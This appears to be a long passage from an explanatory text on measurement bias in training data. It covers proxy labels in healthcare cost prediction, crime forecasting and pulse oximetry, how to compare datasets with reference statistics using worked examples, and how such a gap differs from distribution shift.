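| Label the model learned to predict | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
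| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. If the aim is to predict future cost, the cost label doesn't have this kind of error. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer's choice was reasonable on its face, but note that these programmes work mostly by preventing medical crises and increase some other costs.

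Doctors made the final decisions for most patients but corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same bias, even with 3,695,943 patients, about 75 times as many as in the original analysis. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost as the label with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

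The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), so the count may miss more of their illnesses. If so, the true difference in health is larger than the one the researchers reported.

### Reported crime and actual crime

Developers of crime-forecasting software can use arrests or victims' reports as a proxy for crime. Arrests depend heavily on where officers patrol and whom they stop. PredPol, a large American vendor, therefore said it used no arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. Akpinar and colleagues designed their simulation of Bogotá to test whether victims' reports are a good enough proxy. They used a victim survey as their reference measure and took each district's reporting rate from the same survey.

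The forecasting model, of the kind PredPol used, chose the 50 one-kilometre squares with the most predicted crime each day. It missed most of the hot spots in Usaquén. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it chose 126% of the true number of hot spots, or about 3.3 squares too many each day. Police who followed the forecast would patrol Kennedy too much and Usaquén too little. On average, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy for the model to choose it.

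A model trained on every simulated crime, including the unreported ones, largely avoided these errors. A much simpler method, a moving average of past crimes, produced about the same distortion when trained on reported crimes. The distortion therefore did not come from the forecasting method.

Usaquén, one of the districts that lost hot spots, is among Bogotá's wealthiest. Its reporting rate was below the average of 22.7%, perhaps because it has more burglaries and thefts, which victims may consider less serious. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also had a below-average rate, at 17%. Differential error can harm people whom nobody thought to check on, and an audit that only compared rich districts with poor ones could have missed the error in Usaquén.

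The researchers knew each district's reporting rate, so they tried dividing each prediction by the rate for its district. This gave most districts about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares, because it multiplied every prediction in a district by the same factor. Finding the right squares would take a separate survey of each of hundreds of small areas.

The survey is also a weaker reference than the patients' medical files. If it spread its 10,000 participants evenly over the 19 districts, the rate for Usaquén is based on about 95 victims, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so part of the range across districts, from 13% to 33%, is probably due to chance. The survey also recorded where victims lived, not where the crimes took place. The simulation is good evidence that reporting differences of this size would distort a forecast, but the actual error in each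 district is uncertain.

Reporting rates can also change. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study which found that Milwaukee residents became less likely to report crimes, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. Where few victims report, a small change in the reporting rate has a large effect on recorded crime. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) uses a formal reporting rate of 16.9% from a 2025 survey in Bolivia. If that rate rose to 20% and the number of offences stayed the same, recorded crime would go up by 18%.

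### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

People's decisions distort medical costs and crime reports, but the error in pulse oximeter readings comes from the instrument itself. An oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and calculates the estimate from how much of each the tissue absorbs. The reference measure is a blood sample from an artery.

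In experiments on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that skin pigment makes the absorption of red light respond less to changes in oxygen. As a result, when the oxygen level falls, the pulse oximeter's reading doesn't fall far enough. Tobin and Jubran (2022), in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*, recall reporting in 1990 that oximeters were almost two and a half times less accurate in Black patients on ventilators.

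The finding attracted wide attention only after Michael Sjoding and colleagues published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* in December 2020. They compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients receiving oxygen. Physician's Weekly (2021) reports 10,789 pairs of measurements from the University of Michigan and 37,308 from a second group of patients. A summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) reports how often the true oxygen level was below 88% when the oximeter gave a reassuring reading of 92% to 96%. In Michigan, this was true of 12% of such readings for Black patients and 4% for white patients. In the second group, from several hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6%.

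The difference can affect treatment. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, warns that a hospital may send home a Black patient who has a reading of 92% but whose true oxygen level is dangerously low. The review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* concludes that undetected low oxygen is probably more common among Black patients, but that there are too few comparable studies to draw firm conclusions about whether they suffer more harm as a result.

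Sjoding and colleagues used race as a proxy for skin colour, which varies greatly within any race. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026), Martin, Doidge and colleagues measured skin colour with an optical instrument. They tested 903 intensive care patients with five models of oximeter that England's National Health Service had given people to use at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin, depending on the model.

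Small errors in oximeter readings matter because patients and doctors act on thresholds. The health service had told people at home to seek medical help if their oxygen reading was 94% or below. Among patients whose true level was 92% or lower, the oximeters gave a reading above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin.

An invented example shows how a small error can have such a large effect. Suppose a patient's true level is 92% and an oximeter's readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of the readings will be above 94%. If the oximeter reads 1 point higher on dark skin, about 31% will be above 94%. Yet the root mean square error, the standard measure of an oximeter's accuracy, rises only from 2.0 to 2.2 points. Averaging ten readings would remove much of the scatter but not the extra point.

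Martin and colleagues found that this standard measure showed no consistent pattern by skin colour. Scatter in the readings accounts for most of the measure. All five oximeter models also read too low at high oxygen levels, so the higher readings on dark skin were sometimes more accurate. Patients with dark skin also had fewer false alarms. The patients studied were critically ill, and such patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, so the results may not apply exactly to people at home.

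Regulators have been slow to require better tests. The international standard requires measurements from only ten people, specifies nothing about skin colour, and uses root mean square error as the only measure of a device's accuracy. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended testing on diverse skin tones but did not require it. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour.

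The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a draft of stricter, non-binding recommendations. It calls for tests on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. Unlike the international standard, it also covers how much the error varies with skin colour. According to Undark (2025), makers of oximeters already on sale could submit new data and add a label saying that the device works across skin tones. Martin and colleagues object that the draft would accept a variation of 1.5 points, the largest they found in any of the five models. The recommendations were still a draft when their study appeared in January 2026.

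Oximeter readings go into patients' files and can then enter training data. A model trained to predict low oxygen with these readings as labels would treat the cases the oximeters missed as healthy patients. Blood samples would make better labels, but hospitals take them mainly from people who are already very ill, which brings back the problem of selective labels.

### If every measurement is a proxy

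One could object that every label is a proxy, so calling one a proxy is no criticism. Even a person's height depends on whether shoes and hair count, and standing height may be the wrong thing to measure for someone who uses a wheelchair. The "true" oxygen level in a blood sample is also a reading from another machine.

The objection is right about the word, but it doesn't change the findings. Bathroom scales that add a kilogram to everybody are a poor proxy for weight, but they don't distort a comparison between men and women. A proxy distorts a comparison when people with the same true value get different recorded values because of the group they belong to. Researchers could test for this with cost, reported crime and oximeters because each has a better measure to compare it with. That measure can be imperfect, but its errors have to differ from the proxy's. Checking arrests against convictions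 would reveal little about unequal policing, since nobody is convicted without first coming to the attention of the police.

The better measure also has to be usable, so the criticism is strongest for medical cost, where the diagnoses were already in the patients' files and the manufacturer could switch to them. A police force can't survey every square kilometre each month, and patients at home can't take blood from an artery every morning. Developers who can't use the better measure can still report how large the error is and for whom.

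### Merit

For some constructs, no better measure exists. Employers want to hire on merit, and some proposed methods of fair selection assume that a person's "true quality" can be calculated accurately from the data. Jacobs and Wallach reply that people hold conflicting ideas of what quality is. Two managers who knew everything about an applicant could still disagree about whether merit means the applicant's achievements alone or those achievements considered in light of the obstacles they faced.

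Many American school districts score teachers with "value-added" models, which use changes in students' test results as a proxy for a teacher's effectiveness. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. This is a failure of reliability, which can be detected without knowing how good a teacher he is. Sarah Wysocki got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents. This looks like a failure of convergent validity, though a defender of the scores could argue that the reviews were wrong.

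One widely used model, EVAAS, consistently gives lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white students, poorer students and students still learning English. Either the model's error varies with the school or better teachers avoid those schools. Jacobs and Wallach consider the first explanation far more likely, and they are probably right, given how much else affects a child's test results. But they can't demonstrate it as Obermeyer and colleagues did, because there is no measure of teaching comparable to a count of chronic conditions. Principals and parents could judge teachers instead, but they have biases of their own and may not agree on what good teaching is.

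A school district has no true scores to compare its teachers' scores with, so it can't calculate how large the error is for any group of teachers. It can still check whether the scores jump from year to year, state which idea of good teaching they represent, and look at what happens to teachers who get low ones.

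## Measuring the gap against outside statistics

Outside statistics exist for many of the things that training data describe, though not for good teaching. Governments count workers by age, sex and occupation, and researchers estimate how many internet users speak each language. Such figures, called reference statistics, stand in for the world, *W*, when someone measures how far a dataset departs from it. The official vaccination counts that exposed the errors of two large surveys were reference statistics.

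### From a dataset to a difference

Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs of people at work and wants to know whether older workers appear often enough. The measurement takes six steps:

1. Choose the quantity and the population. The share of workers aged 55 or over is a quantity, but it differs between Japan and India, so the developer has to decide whose workforce the photographs should resemble.
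2. Find reference statistics for that quantity, population and period.
3. Label the dataset for the same attribute. Photographs seldom come with ages, so people or software must estimate them. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *DSAP*, have software estimate demographic attributes such as age and sex for every face, then add up the estimates into a profile of the dataset.
4. Match the categories. If the labels are "adult" and "senior" and the statistics use ten-year bands, someone has to decide where "senior" begins.
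5. Compute a difference.
6. State the uncertainty that each earlier step adds. Labels can be the weakest part, as the region labels for web pages showed.

The figures below are invented.

| Age | Reference, *W* | Photographs, *T* | Ratio, *T* / *W* | Difference, *T* − *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 40% | 60% | 1.50 | +20 points |
| 35 to 54 | 40% | 35% | 0.88 | −5 points |
| 55 and over | 20% | 5% | 0.25 | −15 points |

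The representation ratio, *T*(*x*) / *W*(*x*), is 1 when a group's share of the data equals its share of the population. For workers over 55 it is 0.25, meaning they appear a quarter as often as they should. The difference in shares, *T*(*x*) − *W*(*x*), is −15 percentage points for the same group. Ratios are more informative for small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population and 1% of the data, the shares differ by only one percentage point, but the group appears half as often as it should.

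To summarise all the groups in one number, one can use the total variation distance from the burglary example, which is 0.20 here. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use an index that ecologists developed to compare the species at two sites. It adds up the smaller of the two shares in each category:

similarity = Σ min( *W*(*x*), *T*(*x*) ) = 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.80

This always equals one minus the total variation distance. Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

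*D* = Σ *W*(*x*) ln( *W*(*x*) / *T*(*x*) )

For the photographs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.35) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05), or about 0.17. It is zero when the distributions agree and grows without limit as a group that exists in the world disappears from the data. If the data included no workers over 55, the divergence would be infinite, while the total variation distance could not exceed 1. The divergence also changes if the world distribution *W* and the data distribution *T* swap places, so anyone who reports it has to state the direction.

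Some measures of balance need no outside statistics but still assume a reference. For example, the effective number of groups, the exponential of −Σ *T*(*x*) ln *T*(*x*), reaches its maximum, here 3, when all groups are the same size. The photographs score 2.28. A dataset that matched the workforce exactly would still score below the maximum, at 2.87, because the workforce's age groups differ in size.

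### High correlation with a large error

With many categories, such as hundreds of occupations, researchers often report the correlation between the dataset's figures, *t*, and the reference figures, *w*:

*r* = Σ (*w* − *w̄*)(*t* − *t̄*) / √( Σ (*w* − *w̄*)² × Σ (*t* − *t̄*)² )

The bars mark averages. Because the formula subtracts each source's own average, any error that is the same in every category drops out. Suppose two invented datasets show these percentages of women:

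| Occupation | Reference | Dataset P | Dataset Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Lawyer | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Doctor | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Teacher | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Nurse | 70 | 50 | 90 |

Both datasets have a correlation of 1 with the reference. Yet P leaves out many women in every occupation, and Q exaggerates the differences between occupations, as a stereotype would. The average absolute error, which ignores signs, is 20 points for P and 12 for Q. A correlation can show that a dataset puts occupations in the right order, but finding how far off its figures are requires the error as well.

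Real data can also combine a high correlation with a noticeable average error. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male When Generating*, surveyed people about whether men or women usually do various tasks, and scored the answers from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). For eight comparisons involving household tasks, the survey scores had a correlation of 0.94 with outside benchmarks and an average error of 0.34, about a third of the step from "equally" to "most often women". That error may be acceptable, but a reader could not judge that from the correlation alone.

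### English in chatbot conversations

A simple case is the mix of languages in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of one million conversations between members of the public and 25 language models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered it on a free website between April and August 2023 and trained models on parts of it. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, sampled 600 of the conversations and compared their languages with an estimate of the languages of the world's internet users.

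English accounted for 458 of the 600 conversations sampled, or 76.3%, compared with 25.9% of internet users. The representation ratio is 76.3 / 25.9 = 2.9, and the difference is 50.4 percentage points. Chinese accounted for 1.8% of conversations and 19.4% of users, a ratio of 0.09. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. If Arabic's share of the full collection matched its estimated 5.2% share of internet users, the chance of finding no more than one Arabic conversation in a sample of 600 would be about 4 in 10 trillion.

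That calculation rules out chance variation in the sample, which is the smallest uncertainty here. The margin of error on 76.3% is about 3.4 points. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) counts 777,453 conversations tagged as English in the whole collection, or 77.7%, which is within that margin.

The other steps are uncertain too. Software assigned the language tags, and many of the conversations are about programming, where a pasted block of code may contain English words even if its author speaks another language. The audit's table also puts 17.2% of the sample under "other", which evidently includes Portuguese and Russian, the second and third most common languages in the full collection. We therefore can't tell from the table whether speakers of those languages are missing too.

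The two percentages also differ in that one is a share of conversations and the other a share of people. The conversations came from about 210,000 internet addresses, an average of nearly five conversations per address, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted some batches of similar prompts. Someone who speaks Hindi at home may also write to a chatbot in English because it answers better in English. A shortage of Hindi conversations therefore doesn't prove an equal shortage of Hindi speakers.

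The largest uncertainty comes from the reference figure. Zahra and colleagues credit the 25.9% to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The same figure, along with those for Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian, appears in Internet World Stats' *Internet World Users by Language* (2020), which drew on the agency's data among other sources. The figure is for March 2020, three years before the conversations, and counts each person under only one language, though many people speak several.

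The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet's *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* (2025) uses a different method and gives English a much lower figure of 15.48%, plus or minus 20%. It counts a bilingual person once for each language, so its total is larger than the number of people online. Funredes' *Indicators of Languages in the Internet* (2022) compares an earlier version of these estimates with those of Internet World Stats. The earlier version divides 874 million English speakers online by 5.90 billion speakers of all languages, counting bilingual people more than once, while Internet World Stats divides 1.19 billion English speakers by 4.59 billion people. Dividing the 874 million by the 4.59 billion gives about 19%.

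| Reference share for English | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 25.9% (Internet World Stats) | 2.9 | 50 points |
| 19.1% (the Observatory's speakers, divided by people) | 4.0 | 57 points |
| 15.5% (the Observatory) | 4.9 | 61 points |
| 12.4% (the Observatory's lower limit) | 6.2 | 64 points |

English is heavily over-represented whichever figure is right, but the ratio could be 3 or 6. Zahra and colleagues acknowledged that their reference was open to dispute, and they expected English to be over-represented regardless. All four rows also compare the collection with internet users in general, which assumes it should resemble them. People who used chatbots in 2023 may have been more likely to speak English, so the gap could be smaller for a developer who wanted to serve only them.

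Even correct shares can be misleading. Zahra and colleagues also audited SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI uses to test models, and found that 362 of them, or 8.4%, were about the Global South. Of these, 117 asked when a Colombian municipality was founded, and all came from one contributor, so a count by country would overstate how well the test covers Colombia.

### Women's ages in online pictures

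Age suits this kind of measurement because, unlike merit, it has a definite true value. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines whether the internet makes women look younger than they are. The study covers nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia, Flickr, YouTube and IMDb, as well as nine language models trained on online text.

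The largest set of pictures came from Google searches for 3,495 English words for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and included the top 100 images for each. Software cropped the faces, and three online workers judged the sex and age band of each one. On average, they rated women younger than men by 0.37 of an age band. The difference was 0.29 when the search specified the sex, as in "female doctor", and 0.71 in Wikipedia's pictures. The bands are between 6 and 20 years wide, so these figures don't convert easily into years. The workers also judged faces of people whose ages were known, and showed no bias by sex.

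For celebrities, the researchers could calculate the exact age in each picture from the person's birth date and the date of the photograph.

| Source | Images | Average amount by which women were younger |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 451,562 | 6.5 years |
| Wikipedia | 57,972 | 3.27 years |
| Google Images | 149,889 | 5.35 years |

In all three, the most common age for women was in the twenties. For men it was 40 on IMDb and 50 in Google Images.

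These figures are the most precise in the study, but they don't measure a gap between the world and its record, because no reference shows the actual ages of famous men and women. If studios hire younger actresses, accurate photographs will show younger actresses. Guilbeault and colleagues think the celebrity figures probably reflect the industry's hiring and its treatment of women, which would make them evidence of societal bias rather than statistical bias.

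In UTK, a collection of faces for training image software, women were 5.12 years younger than men on average. In a set of YouTube clips of celebrities, 33% of the women were labeled "young", compared with 20% of the men. A model trained on either dataset can learn to associate women with youth.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in text using language models. These models represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words that are used in similar ways. The researchers used these numbers to place each kind of person on one scale from female to male and another from young to old. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the correlation between "male" and "old" was 0.87, and the other eight models had the same pattern. In official US figures for 594 occupations in 2023, the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and its workers' median age was −0.05,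 which is indistinguishable from zero.

The scales behind this contrast measure associations between words, not people's ages. The list also includes ranks, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", whose holders do differ in age, so an association between women and junior ranks could account for part of the 0.87.

### The comparison with the US census

To compare the pictures with the workforce, Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of their categories to occupations in the US census. No available table gives the ages of men and women by occupation, so they used the nearest official figures, which give the median age of each sex in five broad industries from 2019 to 2023. To match those figures, they averaged the pictures within each occupation, then across the occupations in each industry.

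The correlation between the pictures and the official figures was only 0.13. Men were older than women in Google's pictures for all five industries, but in the official figures women were older in sales, production and services every year, and in natural resources in two of the years. In sales, natural resources and management, the age difference was larger in the pictures than in any year of the official figures.

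The stated uncertainty range for the correlation, 0.11 to 0.15, is too narrow. A range that small would require thousands of independent data points, but five industries, two sexes and five years provide only 50 reference figures. Counting 867 occupations separately adds no information about the workforce, because every occupation in an industry gets the same figure.

Averaging by industry can also create a false reversal. Suppose an industry has two occupations, each with equal numbers of men and women. One has 900 workers, and its women are on average 2 years older than its men. The other has 100 workers, and its men are on average 6 years older. Across all the workers, women are older by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.2 years. But if each occupation counts equally, as in the averages of the pictures, men are older by (6 − 2) / 2 = 2 years. Accurate pictures would then seem to reverse the real age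 gap. This could explain a reversal in one industry, but it is less likely to explain reversals in the same direction across several.

The reference data also cover only the United States, while web pictures come from everywhere. Guilbeault and colleagues repeated the searches from six cities around the world and found women younger each time, so the pattern doesn't depend on searching from New York. But the repeated searches don't show how old working women are in the other countries where the photographs were taken. The comparison is fairly good evidence that the pictures exaggerate women's youth relative to American workers, but it isn't enough to estimate how many years younger they make, say, a female accountant appear.

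The researchers also found that men were more likely to look older than women in pictures of better-paid and more prestigious occupations. The correlations were about 0.1, so pay and prestige explain very little of the variation.

### What the pictures do to people's estimates

Guilbeault and colleagues then tested whether seeing such pictures changes what people believe. They recruited 500 Americans, and 459 finished the task. One group searched Google for pictures of occupations, uploaded one for each, and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. The control group searched for things like apples and guitars before making the same kind of estimate. Each participant covered 22 of 54 occupations.

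People who had uploaded a picture of a woman guessed an average age 5.46 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man. But the participants chose their own pictures, and someone who already thinks of an occupation as young and female may choose a picture of a woman for that reason. The comparison with the control group is safer because participants were assigned to groups at random. Relative to that group, uploading a picture of a woman lowered the estimate by 1.75 years, and uploading a picture of a man raised it by 0.64 years.

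Control participants already guessed that workers were 2.15 years younger in occupations they considered female. In the group that saw pictures, the difference was 0.84 years larger. Searching for pictures evidently strengthened an existing association, though by much less than the 5.46 years suggests. Control participants also gave higher ideal hiring ages for occupations they associated with men (a correlation of 0.58).

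For the final test, in June 2024, the researchers used ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) to write 34,560 résumés for applicants to the 54 occupations. They used 16 female and 16 male names, chosen to be similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of experience. When ChatGPT chose the applicant's sex itself, the women were still 1.3 years younger.

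ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's. Over 30 years that adds up to 1.2 points, a small advantage that could still matter to an employer who interviews only the top few. Young women scored higher than young men. The test compares two sets of names, so it needs no census, but it can't show which set of ages is closer to reality or trace the ages to particular training data. In Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault says the companies' secrecy about training makes it nearly impossible to know how models pick up such biases.

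### When the reference misses people too

The main objection to all these measurements is that a reference is also a record. Somebody designed the census form, some people didn't answer it, and others gave answers that fitted none of its boxes. Let *W*′ be the share in the reference statistics and *W* the true share. Then

*T* − *W*′ = (*T* − *W*) + (*W* − *W*′)

The measured difference is the true gap plus the error in the reference, and the subtraction can't separate them.

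Suppose women make up half of a country's farmers. A labour survey records each person's main occupation, and many women who both farm and keep house answer "housewife". Out of every 100 farmers of each sex, the survey counts 90 men and 45 women as farmers, so women make up one third of its total. A set of photographs in which one third of the farmers are women would match the survey but leave out many women. An accurate set, with equal numbers of men and women, would seem to over-represent women by 17 points.

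Kazemi and colleagues asked 695 adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria which sex usually does each of 22 kinds of work, including 12 occupations. They compared the answers with official labour statistics for the two countries that had suitable figures.

| Occupations compared | Correlation between survey and official figures |
|---|---|
| United States, all 12 | 0.95 |
| India, all 12 | 0.42 |
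| India, formal jobs such as doctor and engineer | 0.89 |
| India, informal work such as farming and handicrafts | −0.01 |

Kazemi and colleagues attribute the disagreement about informal work to the official surveys, which earlier research has found to under-count women in such work. If they are right, an auditor who used the official figures for farming in India could wrongly judge a dataset accurate because the figures themselves under-count women.

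The comparison alone can't prove which source is wrong. The participants were recruited through Facebook advertisements and were younger, more urban and better educated than their countries' populations, so they may know little about who does the farming. They also reported impressions, which can contain stereotypes. Each Indian correlation rests on only a handful of occupations. With five formal jobs, a correlation of 0.89 is statistically compatible with anything from nearly 0 to 0.99. But the good agreement on formal jobs makes it less likely that the participants were simply poor judges, and the earlier research on under-counting is independent evidence against the official figures.

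A comparison can miss an error that the reference and the training data share. The American crime survey leaves out homeless people, who probably also write little of the text on the web, so comparing the two would not reveal the omission.

### Working with imperfect references

An auditor who has several references with different weaknesses can report a range instead of relying on a single one. If the true share lies between a low figure *L* and a high figure *H*, the gap lies between *T* − *H* and *T* − *L*. For English in the chatbot conversations, the gap is about 50 to 64 points, so English is overrepresented even at the low end of the range.

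Sometimes even the direction of the gap is uncertain. Funredes compares the survey firm W3Techs' estimate that 62.9% of the web was in English in 2022 with the Observatory's estimate of 19.6%. A training set that was half English would have about 13 percentage points too little English by the first estimate and 30 too much by the second. Funredes attributes most of the difference to W3Techs assigning each website a single language based on its home page, which ignores translated versions. The Observatory has an obvious interest in this dispute, and its figure comes from a model of speakers, internet access and other indicators instead of a count of pages. Until it is clear which estimate is better, an honest auditor would report both results.

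Comparing two datasets with each other is easier than comparing either with an outside statistic. If one is 80% English and the other 60%, the first has 20 points more English whatever the correct figure is. A developer can therefore check whether a new version of a dataset has moved in the intended direction without knowing exactly how far it remains from the correct figure.

Errors in the labels are easier to correct than errors in the reference, provided someone has tested the labelling method on cases with known answers. Suppose software recognises a share *s* of the people over 55 and wrongly puts a share *m* of younger people in that group. If the true share of people over 55 in the photographs is *p*, the software will report

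reported share = *s* × *p* + *m* × (1 − *p*)

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (reported share − *m*) / (*s* − *m*)

If the software correctly labels *s* = 80% of older workers and mislabels *m* = 5% of younger workers as older, a reported share of 8.75% means a true share of (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 5%. The software nearly doubles the apparent number of older workers because there are so many more younger workers that even a 5% error rate adds many false cases.

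The correction works only if the error rates hold for the photographs in question. Software tested on passport pictures may do worse on people in hard hats. If it recognises older men more reliably than older women, the developer needs separate error rates for each sex, or the correction will create a false difference between them.

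## How the gap differs from distribution shift

An auditor measures the gap by comparing training data with outside information about the world. Developers more often check for distribution shift, which is a difference between training data and the data their model receives in use. Either can occur without the other, and the usual checks for shift can't detect a gap that stays the same from year to year.

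### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let *x* stand for the inputs a model receives, such as a patient's symptoms, and *y* for the label it should predict, such as whether the patient has flu. As before, *T* is the distribution in the training data and *U* the distribution in use. Distribution shift means that some combinations of *x* and *y* are more or less common in use than in training:

*T*(*x*, *y*) ≠ *U*(*x*, *y*)

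The main kinds of distribution shift differ in what changes and what stays the same. The vertical bar means "given", so *T*(*y* | *x*) is how likely the label *y* is given the input *x*.

- **Covariate shift:** *T*(*x*) ≠ *U*(*x*), but *T*(*y* | *x*) = *U*(*y* | *x*). More people with coughs visit the clinic, but a cough is as likely as before to mean flu.
- **Label shift:** *T*(*y*) ≠ *U*(*y*), but *T*(*x* | *y*) = *U*(*x* | *y*). Flu becomes more common, but it causes coughs as often as before.
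- **Concept shift:** *T*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *U*(*y* | *x*). A new virus also causes coughs, so a cough is less likely to mean flu.

Label shift usually also changes how likely each label is for a given input. Suppose 20% of patients have flu, and 80% of those with flu and 10% of the others have a cough. Of every 100 patients, 16 + 8 = 24 have a cough, and two thirds of those 24 have flu. If half of all patients have flu, 40 + 5 = 45 have a cough, and 89% of those 45 have flu. A model that learned the two-thirds figure would now give far too low an estimate, although the disease hasn't changed.

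*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) uses "data drift" for any change over time in the combinations of inputs and labels, but notes that some researchers use the term only for changes in the inputs.

### Four cases of the burglary example

In the burglary example, districts A and B have 100 burglaries each, and residents report 80% of them in A and 40% in B. Suppose a developer trains a model on one year's police record and uses it on the next year's, so that *U* is the distribution in the new record. The table shows four things that could happen between the two years. In the last case, residents report every burglary in both years. All distances are total variation distances.

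| What happens | Training record (A, B) | Next year's record (A, B) | Shift: *T* to *U* | Gap: *W* to *T* | Gap in the new record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 80, 40 | 80, 40 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Reporting in B rises to 80% | 80, 40 | 80, 80 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Burglaries in A halve | 80, 40 | 40, 40 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Full reporting, and burglaries in A halve | 100, 100 | 50, 100 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

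If nothing changes, the model predicts the new record perfectly and is wrong about burglaries by the same amount as before.

If reporting in B rises to 80%, the record changes without any change in the world, and the model's forecasts no longer match the record. The model was always wrong about burglaries, and the new record is the first accurate one, but the developer would probably conclude that the model has gone out of date. Retraining on the new record would correct both the mismatch and the original error.

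If burglaries in A halve, the new record will be split equally between the districts, but only a third of burglaries will happen in A. Retraining would lower the model's estimate of A's share from two thirds to one half, which is still too high.

With full reporting, the record is accurate in both years and the model is merely old. Retraining gives the right answer.

An old model's error about the present is the sum of the shift and the gap in the new record, provided both keep their signs. If *W*₂ is the world in the second year, then for district A

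*T*(A) − *W*₂(A) = [ *T*(A) − *U*(A) ] + [ *U*(A) − *W*₂(A) ]

When burglaries in A halve under the original reporting rates, this is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. But the two parts can cancel. Suppose burglaries in A double instead. The record would show 160 in A and 40 in B, so A's recorded share would be 4/5, while its true share would be 2/3. The old model already predicts 2/3, though only by coincidence, and retraining it on fresh data would make it less accurate.

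### Why the usual checks miss a constant gap

Let *r*(*x*) be the share of events of type *x* that enter the record. The training data then have the distribution

*T*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) *W*(*x*) / Σ *r*(*x*) *W*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all types. If neither *r* nor *W* changes, next year's record has the same distribution, whatever *r* is. The rows that a developer holds out for testing have it too. Neither comparison contains any information about *r*, because the same recording process produced both sides.

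A drift detector is software that compares recent data with training data and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. If reporting in B rises to 80%, a standard statistical test would find a difference that chance alone would produce only about 0.5% of the time, so the detector would probably raise an alarm. If nothing changes, it should not raise one, and another hundred years of records would only make the developer more confident that nothing is wrong.

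The gap can also grow without a detector registering any change. If burglaries in B doubled to 200 and the reporting rate there fell to 20%, the record would still show 80 burglaries in A and 40 in B. A's true share would be 1/3, so the gap would have doubled from 1/6 to 1/3.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, make the same point about medical images: even a model with no errors on test data from the same distribution would reproduce the bias in its training data. They also examine methods that stop a model from using information about a patient's group, such as sex or race. They prove that if the training and test data have the same distribution, such a method can't remove information that an ordinary model would use without losing something that helps with the test. Ordinary training uses this information only when it helps predict the recorded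 labels, so removing it lowers performance on a test with the same kind of labels. The proof assumes unlimited data, but it helps explain why benchmarks of this kind found no consistent benefit from these methods.

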